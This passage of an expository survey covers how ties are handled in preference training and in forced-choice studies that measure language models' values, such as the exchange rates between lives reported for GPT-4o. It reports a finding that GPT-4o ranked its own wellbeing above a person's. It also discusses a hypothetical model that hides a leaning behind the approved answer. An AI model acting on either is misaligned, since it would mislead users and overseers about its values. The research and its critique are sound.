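The second experiment held the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter, half or three-quarters of the picks with ties changed accuracy on the outside benchmark by less than two points, so ties were about as useful for training as picks. When every comparison was a tie, accuracy fell to chance or below. *RENEW* (2026), which trains networks to predict what happens next in simple puzzles, also found only small and inconsistent differences between dropping ties and giving them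 half labels.

The method assumes that the average label for a pair stays the same whichever set of buttons annotators have, an assumption Liu, Pan and colleagues call the wisdom of the crowd. If it holds, people who answer "same" when given three buttons would split evenly if they had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues tested that assumption in their kidney survey and rejected it. Liu, Pan and colleagues could not test it in their experiments because they generated the labels in a way that guaranteed it.

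Other developers have adjusted the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Meta tried for Llama 2. It subtracts a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores before calculating the loss, so that training pushes harder for a wide gap when annotators express a strong preference. The margin was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", so the loss treated a near-tie as an ordinary forced pick.

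Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the thresholds between grades from the data, much as Agresti did for typewriter ribbons. This answers part of the objection to tie models, since nobody has to tune the thresholds by hand and the method works for any number of grades.

Three language models were trained on each of two sets of human comparisons with seven grades and tested on two benchmarks, giving 12 cases. The best version of the method had the highest average score in 7 of them, so it does not clearly beat the hand-made adjustments. Its advantage over plain Bradley–Terry looks larger. In one comparison it made 282 errors instead of 433, and the average gap in favour of the wrong answer fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of the drop in the gap may only reflect a change of scale, because the method penalises large thresholds, which tends to shrink all the gaps.

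The middle grade is also ambiguous, because Afsharrad and colleagues define it as finding the answers about equal or being unsure which is better. Christiano and colleagues kept these two cases separate.

### Ties on public leaderboards

Ties are much more common when people can report them. On websites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two chatbots and can declare a tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found that ties made up 30 to 40 percent of the votes in three data sets.

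*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots using a version of the Bradley–Terry model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that earlier work on the site counted a tie as halfway between a win and a loss, and it examines Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's model as alternatives.

Counting each tie as half a win for both chatbots brings the ratings closer together, just as it narrowed the gap between patients A and B, but it may hardly change the order of the chatbots. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) rated chatbots from about 1.8 million votes and found a correlation of 0.999 between ratings that counted ties as half wins and ratings based only on decisive votes. Chatbots with nearly equal ratings could still swap places.

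That analysis also gave each chatbot half a win when the visitor voted that both answers were bad, so two useless answers affect the ratings in the same way as two excellent ones. This is reasonable for ranking chatbots against each other, but you can't tell from the ratings alone how often a chatbot gives an acceptable answer.

The evidence that a draw means equal ability is weak. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* linked draws to the kind of question visitors ask, and found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1 to 3 percent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that related chatbots tie more often than the standard model predicts. Accounting for which chatbots are related improved the model's predictions 4 to 20 times as much for votes between related chatbots as for votes overall. Related chatbots may write such similar answers that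 visitors have little to choose between, even when one chatbot is better on average.

### When both moral answers are acceptable, or neither is

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. One answer recommends telling her and the other recommends staying out of it, with equally good reasons. Many annotators may think that both answers are acceptable, or that the two considerations are incomparable. If they have to choose, they may pick the answer that sounds more confident. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may reward a confident tone even when an answer is wrong.

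If annotators pick the first answer 60 percent of the time, ideal DPO with β at 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by 58. A chatbot that used to recommend each course half the time would then recommend telling the friend 98 percent of the time, even if no annotator thought the other answer was worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference".

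Half-and-half labels would leave the odds unchanged. This avoids adding a false preference, but it isn't neutral, because a chatbot that originally recommended telling the friend nine times out of ten would continue to do so. A developer who wants the chatbot to present both views has to include answers that do this and let annotators compare them with the one-sided answers.

Suppose both answers are bad. One advises the user to threaten the husband, and the other advises posting the evidence online. An annotator who has to choose may pick the second as less dangerous. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to recommend posting the evidence, relative to making threats. A half-and-half label would not record that she objects to both answers, because it marks them as equal and lowers neither score.

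In a Bradley–Terry reward model, no label on a single pair of answers can record whether both are good or both are bad, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero is arbitrary separately for each prompt, so a developer has no obvious score below which to block answers.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds a rating of good, normal or bad to the comparisons. Its reward model estimates how likely an answer is to receive each rating on a fixed scale, instead of giving it a single score. Two acceptable answers can both get high ratings, and two bad ones low ratings. If annotators disagree about whether an answer is acceptable, the estimate can peak at both ends of the scale. The ratings changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one point, but those benchmarks mostly test which answer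 people prefer, so they would miss much of the benefit.

For moral questions, annotators could rate each answer as acceptable or unacceptable before comparing the two, with separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare". If they rate both answers unacceptable, they also need space to write a better one, because the ratings alone do not show what the chatbot should say instead.

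## Measuring a language model's values with forced choices

Training can leave a chatbot with moral leanings its developers never intended, including some that came from how annotators broke ties. Researchers want to know which moral judgements a model has learned before people rely on its advice about medicine or charity. The usual answer to a direct question is that the model does not rank one group's lives above another's, so many researchers give models forced choices and fit a utility scale to the picks.

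### From 500 outcomes to the price of a life

Much of the recent debate concerns *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the models to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

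They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own amount of noise. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only 8,965, concentrating on pairs with similar estimated utilities. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, gave its more common answer to a pair 90 percent of the time on average. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 percent of its preferences on new pairs. For a simulated model that answered at random, these figures were 59 and 50 percent.

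Larger models were more decisive and had fewer preference cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also interpreted decisiveness as a sign that preferences were becoming complete, meaning that the model can rank every pair. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no ranking for a pair, and it will look decisive if it settles such pairs by a consistent rule.

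The most widely discussed results are exchange rates between lives. The researchers asked about saving different numbers of people from different countries, and found that the utility of saving N people from country X closely followed the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

Here b is the utility of saving one person from that country, and a measures how fast utility rises with the number saved. Two groups have equal value when their curves give the same utility. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also report that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

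These ratios depend heavily on how much the model responds to numbers. If two countries have the same a, the number of Americans who are worth one Japanese person is

exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a).

Suppose a model picks the Japanese person 64 percent of the time when one life is at stake on each side. If the noise in each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the two utilities differ by 0.5. The exchange rate is then ten to one if saving ten times as many people also raises utility by 0.5, but only 1.8 to one if it raises utility by 2. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country or that its choices depend little on how many people are saved.

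### When a model always answers "A"

Models sometimes give the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o tended to do this with "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with "B". This happened mainly on pairs where neither outcome was a clear favourite.

Mazeika and colleagues make the usual defence of forced choices in an appendix, arguing that models express indifference by picking the same letter in both orders. If a model answers "A" all 20 times, ten in each order, each outcome gets ten picks, and averaging over the two orders gives a 50–50 split.

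They give two pieces of evidence. In the first, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It always takes the money when the sum is $10,000 and the car when the sum is $1,000, but at $3,000 it answers "A" in both orders. The second is that, across many models, utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders predicted new choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. Mazeika and colleagues call this strong evidence that the habit indicates neutrality and does not undermine the model's other preferences.

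We would also expect this evidence from a model that has a preference about every pair but leans towards the first answer. Suppose being listed first adds 4 to the log-odds that the model picks an outcome. The table shows how often such a model would pick the money.

| Utility of the money minus utility of the car | Picks the money when it is listed first | Picks the money when it is listed second | Average | Without the lean |
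|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | almost 100% | 98% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 3% | 51% | 62% |
| −8 | 2% | almost 0% | 1% | almost 0% |

This model almost always answers "A" in the middle row, although it slightly prefers the money. Averaging over both orders would improve its fitted utilities too, because the bias toward "A" cancels out, but it would make a slight preference look like indifference. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana describe the same ambiguity in judgements of loudness.

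The car example also can't be used to distinguish indifference from incomparability, because the sums are so far apart. A small-improvement test would raise the $3,000 to, say, $3,100. If GPT-4o still answered "A" each time, the two options might be incomparable for it, or its tendency to answer "A" might outweigh a small preference.

Even if Mazeika and colleagues are right about the letter "A", averaging over the order of the options can't correct for a model that breaks ties using their content, for example by always picking the person from the poorer country.

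Mazeika and colleagues checked that GPT-4o's utilities were stable when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options or placed them after long software-engineering tasks. All of these versions still made the model choose, so a model that used nationality only to break ties could pass every check.

### Adding a neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested what happens when the model can decline to favour either person. They used the same 11 countries as the exchange-rate study and asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another. In one version, it answered on a five-point scale from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", with "no preference" in the middle. The other version omitted the middle option.

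On a five-point scale with "no preference" as the middle answer, GPT-4o gave that answer for every pair of countries, so all 11 countries got the same score. On a four-point scale without that option, it favoured some countries over others. If its five-point answers were accurate, all its choices on the four-point scale were tie-breaks.

The experiment differs from the original in three ways.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
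|---|---|---|
| Answers | "A" or "B" | A rating from 1 to 5, or from 1 to 4 |
| People saved | Different numbers on each side | One on each side |
| Result | Exchange rates from fitted curves | Average rating for each country |

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the preferences with a different method. Their results do show that a ranking of countries can come from a format with no neutral answer. But they did not test the claim that GPT-4o would give up ten Americans for one Japanese person, because they never varied the numbers.

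A follow-up could ask the model to choose between saving one Japanese person and saving ten Americans, and keep "no preference" as an option. A model that values all lives equally should save the ten. If it answered "no preference", it would not be valuing lives equally in any ordinary sense. It might be refusing to compare groups of people at all, like the 40 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants who said driverless cars should treat larger and smaller groups equally.

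GPT-4o may also have answered "no preference" because developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of. It is unclear whether that answer or its forced choices reflect its real preferences, just as it was unclear for the people who declared men and women equal and then mostly chose women. A model that reliably gives the approved answer when it is available could still have a leaning that affects decisions where the approved answer is less obvious.

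The paper's other results are a reason for caution about both answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from public opinion surveys and found that trivial changes, such as listing the answers in reverse order, often had large effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift frequently exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions. If a model's answers depend this much on format, it might choose the middle of a five-point scale for reasons unrelated to equality. The researchers could check this by adding easy pairs, such as saving a person or a houseplant, and seeing whether the model still answers "no preference", which would show that it was just choosing the middle.

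### What the model thinks it is choosing

The original question is also ambiguous because it describes the two options as observations about the state of the world. A model could treat them as news and choose the one it would rather hear. News that doctors have saved 1,000 Americans from a terminal illness also implies that 1,000 Americans had one, and how good the news is depends on what the model already believed. Mazeika and colleagues list a version of this problem among their limitations. A model that believes cancer has already been cured, for instance, may assign little utility to the observation that it has been cured.

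One reader reran the experiment with the published code but spelled out the consequences of the options. For example, the reader added the deaths of 600 people from one group to an option that would otherwise mention only saving 500 people from the other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then had much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, although the exchange rates did not fall all the way to one. Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so we should not expect the utilities to match exactly.

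This reply is reasonable, but it makes the original results less alarming. If a small exchange rate is correct for choosing whom to save and a large one for choosing between pieces of news, the large one does not show that the model would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

Mazeika also said that exchange rates come much closer to one when models can reason before they answer. He compared the two sets of results to fast and slow thinking in people. On this view, the quick answers show a leaning that the model corrects when it has time. But a model with no preference could produce the same pattern if it followed the strongest cue when it had to answer immediately and disregarded that cue as irrelevant when it could reason. Under either explanation, a test that allows only a single-letter answer is a poor guide to a chatbot that normally reasons before it answers.

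### Abstract values and concrete dilemmas

If forced choices reveal a model's values, its answers to abstract questions should match what it does in particular cases. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 24 language models in *Mind the Gap*. They asked each model which value should take priority in every possible pair of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They also gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which two possible actions served different values. For example, reporting a lie might serve truthfulness, while letting it continue might protect a patient.

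The researchers ranked the 16 values once from the abstract answers and once from the dilemmas. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In some versions the model had to choose, and in others it could also answer "equal" or "it depends". The table shows the effect of adding these neutral answers.

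| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher for most models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Models often chose the neutral answers, which made up between 48.2 and 100 percent of responses to the abstract questions, depending on the model. "It depends" is often a sensible answer when someone asks whether privacy matters more than truthfulness in general.

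The second row is good evidence that forced picks on the abstract questions contain many tie-breaks. Once the researchers removed the pairs on which a model was neutral, its remaining answers better predicted its choices in the dilemmas. The same result also supports forced choice. The dilemmas in that row had no neutral answer, yet a model's picks in them largely followed the priorities it had expressed when it could answer neutrally. Llama's correlation would not have reached 0.7 if all the forced picks in the dilemmas had been arbitrary.

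The collapse in the third row is harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, leaving very few picks to rank the values with. A correlation near zero might mean that the models have no stable priorities in concrete cases, or only that they gave too few decisive answers to measure those priorities. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in this case.

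Mahajan and colleagues added to the problem by dropping neutral answers and ranking each value in the abstract questions by its share of wins in the rest. Suppose a model prefers privacy to creativity but answers "it depends" whenever privacy is compared with any other value. Privacy then wins 100 percent of its decided comparisons and ranks at or near the top, although the model never chose it over truthfulness. Under Davidson's model, the neutral answers would instead count as evidence that privacy is close to the other values, an interpretation that fits "equal" better than "it depends". Mahajan and colleagues conclude that future work should model neutral answers instead of discarding them.

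The researchers also tried to make behaviour match the stated values by putting each model's own ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow that ranking strictly. This rarely improved the correlation and often lowered it. One possible reason is that the ranking had 16 separate places and no ties, even for a model that had been neutral about most pairs, so the model may have been instructed to act on priorities it didn't have.

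### Do the utilities guide behaviour?

A preference that matters should affect more than answers to a questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. It fitted utilities for seven models, most much newer than GPT-4o, over outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and never fewer than 88.9 percent.

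The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical incidents. They told the model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

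| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Clear effects in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urgent appeal to do well or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | not counted |

(The last column covers every combination of seven models and four tasks.)

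The 95 percent confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so any effect of the preferred outcomes was small. The other rows rule out some simple explanations for this result. The models could write better when the prompt urged them to, and the judges could detect the difference. The models also responded to the promised outcomes in some cases, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

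One objection is that most of the comparisons were between two good outcomes. A writer who would rather save Japanese people than Americans still has an excellent reason to do her best for the Americans. We would then expect prompts with either outcome to produce better writing than a prompt with no outcome, but Zhou and Ackerman report that even the preferred outcomes did not.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference will motivate a model elsewhere. However, they also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice is much closer to answering a forced choice than writing a good translation is. A preference that affects donation advice could do harm even if it never makes the model try harder.

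### The same question inside a task

When people ask a chatbot to compare lives, the comparison is usually part of a larger writing task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested forced choices in five settings. The model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or it saw the question on its own. It could reason briefly before choosing. Five models made more than 1.2 million decisions in total.

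In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits. Two of the traits have factual answers, such as which country has the higher life expectancy. The other four are matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", where having no preference would be reasonable. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices made under every pair of settings. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of the 300 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5 percent.

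This test was conservative because it used only choices that stayed the same when the two countries swapped places. About a fifth of the trials failed that check. Trhlik and colleagues set them aside as ambiguous, whereas Mazeika and colleagues would interpret many of them as indifference.

The second experiment measured utilities for 50 outcomes. The broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed much the same across settings, but rankings within a kind often changed. The median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one, leaving its direction the same, but it could reverse a rate of two to one by turning it into 0.8 to one.

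These shifts fit the idea that models without a firm preference follow cues from the setting. But a model could also have a preference and set it aside to suit the task. A human scriptwriter might choose the more exciting country for a video and the more respectable one for a school essay without changing her mind about either. Trhlik and colleagues describe a model as having a family of stances, one for each context, with the bare question as just another context. If they are right, the answer to the bare question doesn't reveal an underlying view any more than the other answers do.

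### A real leaning or a manufactured one

The table shows how five hypothetical models would answer three questions about saving Japanese and American lives.

| Model | One life each, forced | One life each, neutral answer allowed | One Japanese or two Americans, forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values Japanese lives much more | Japanese | Japanese | Japanese |
| Values lives equally, breaks ties by position | Depends on the order | No preference | Americans |
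| Values lives equally, breaks ties by country | Japanese | No preference | Americans |
| Has no view on whom to save, follows country when forced | Japanese | No preference | Japanese |
| Values Japanese lives more but gives the approved answer when it can | Japanese | No preference | Japanese |

In the study by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o's answer to the second question counts against the first row, and the exchange rate of ten to one counts against the second and third. A model that valued the lives equally would choose several Americans over one Japanese person, so choosing the one Japanese person can't be a tie-break. Varying the number of people in the original experiment therefore partly served the same purpose as Savage's small bonus. This is the best argument that Mazeika and colleagues found more than arbitrary tie-breaks.

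That argument assumes that GPT-4o's direct answers matched the fitted curves and that it treated the question as a choice of whom to save. The much smaller exchange rates under the reworded prompt cast doubt on the second assumption. The studies also used different wordings and answer scales, so GPT-4o's behavior may not match any single row of the table.

The last two rows are identical, even though one model has a leaning that forced choice reveals and the other has no view until it has to choose. More questions of these three kinds could not distinguish them. A researcher would have to look at how the model behaves when it isn't asked to compare countries, for example by giving it charity applications that differ only in where the patients live and letting it award any amount to each. A model with a hidden leaning should give more to Japanese patients, while one that follows nationality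 only when it has to choose should give both groups the same amount.

For some uses this distinction doesn't matter. If a hospital plans to have a model recommend one of two patients for a bed, the model will face a forced choice every time, and a bad tie-breaking rule will harm patients as much as a bad value. The hospital should measure the forced picks, using its own forms and instructions because the results vary so much with context. It could also remove much of the problem by letting the model report that two patients have equal claims and deciding those cases by lottery.

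The distinction matters more to a developer who wants to change the model's values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the votes of simulated citizens, which raised its agreement with the majority from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. A larger language model played six citizens for each question, and every citizen had to vote for one of the two outcomes. If the citizens had no preference, their tie-breaks became the new model's values. The training target for each pair is a probability, so a citizen with no preference could instead count as half a vote for each outcome.
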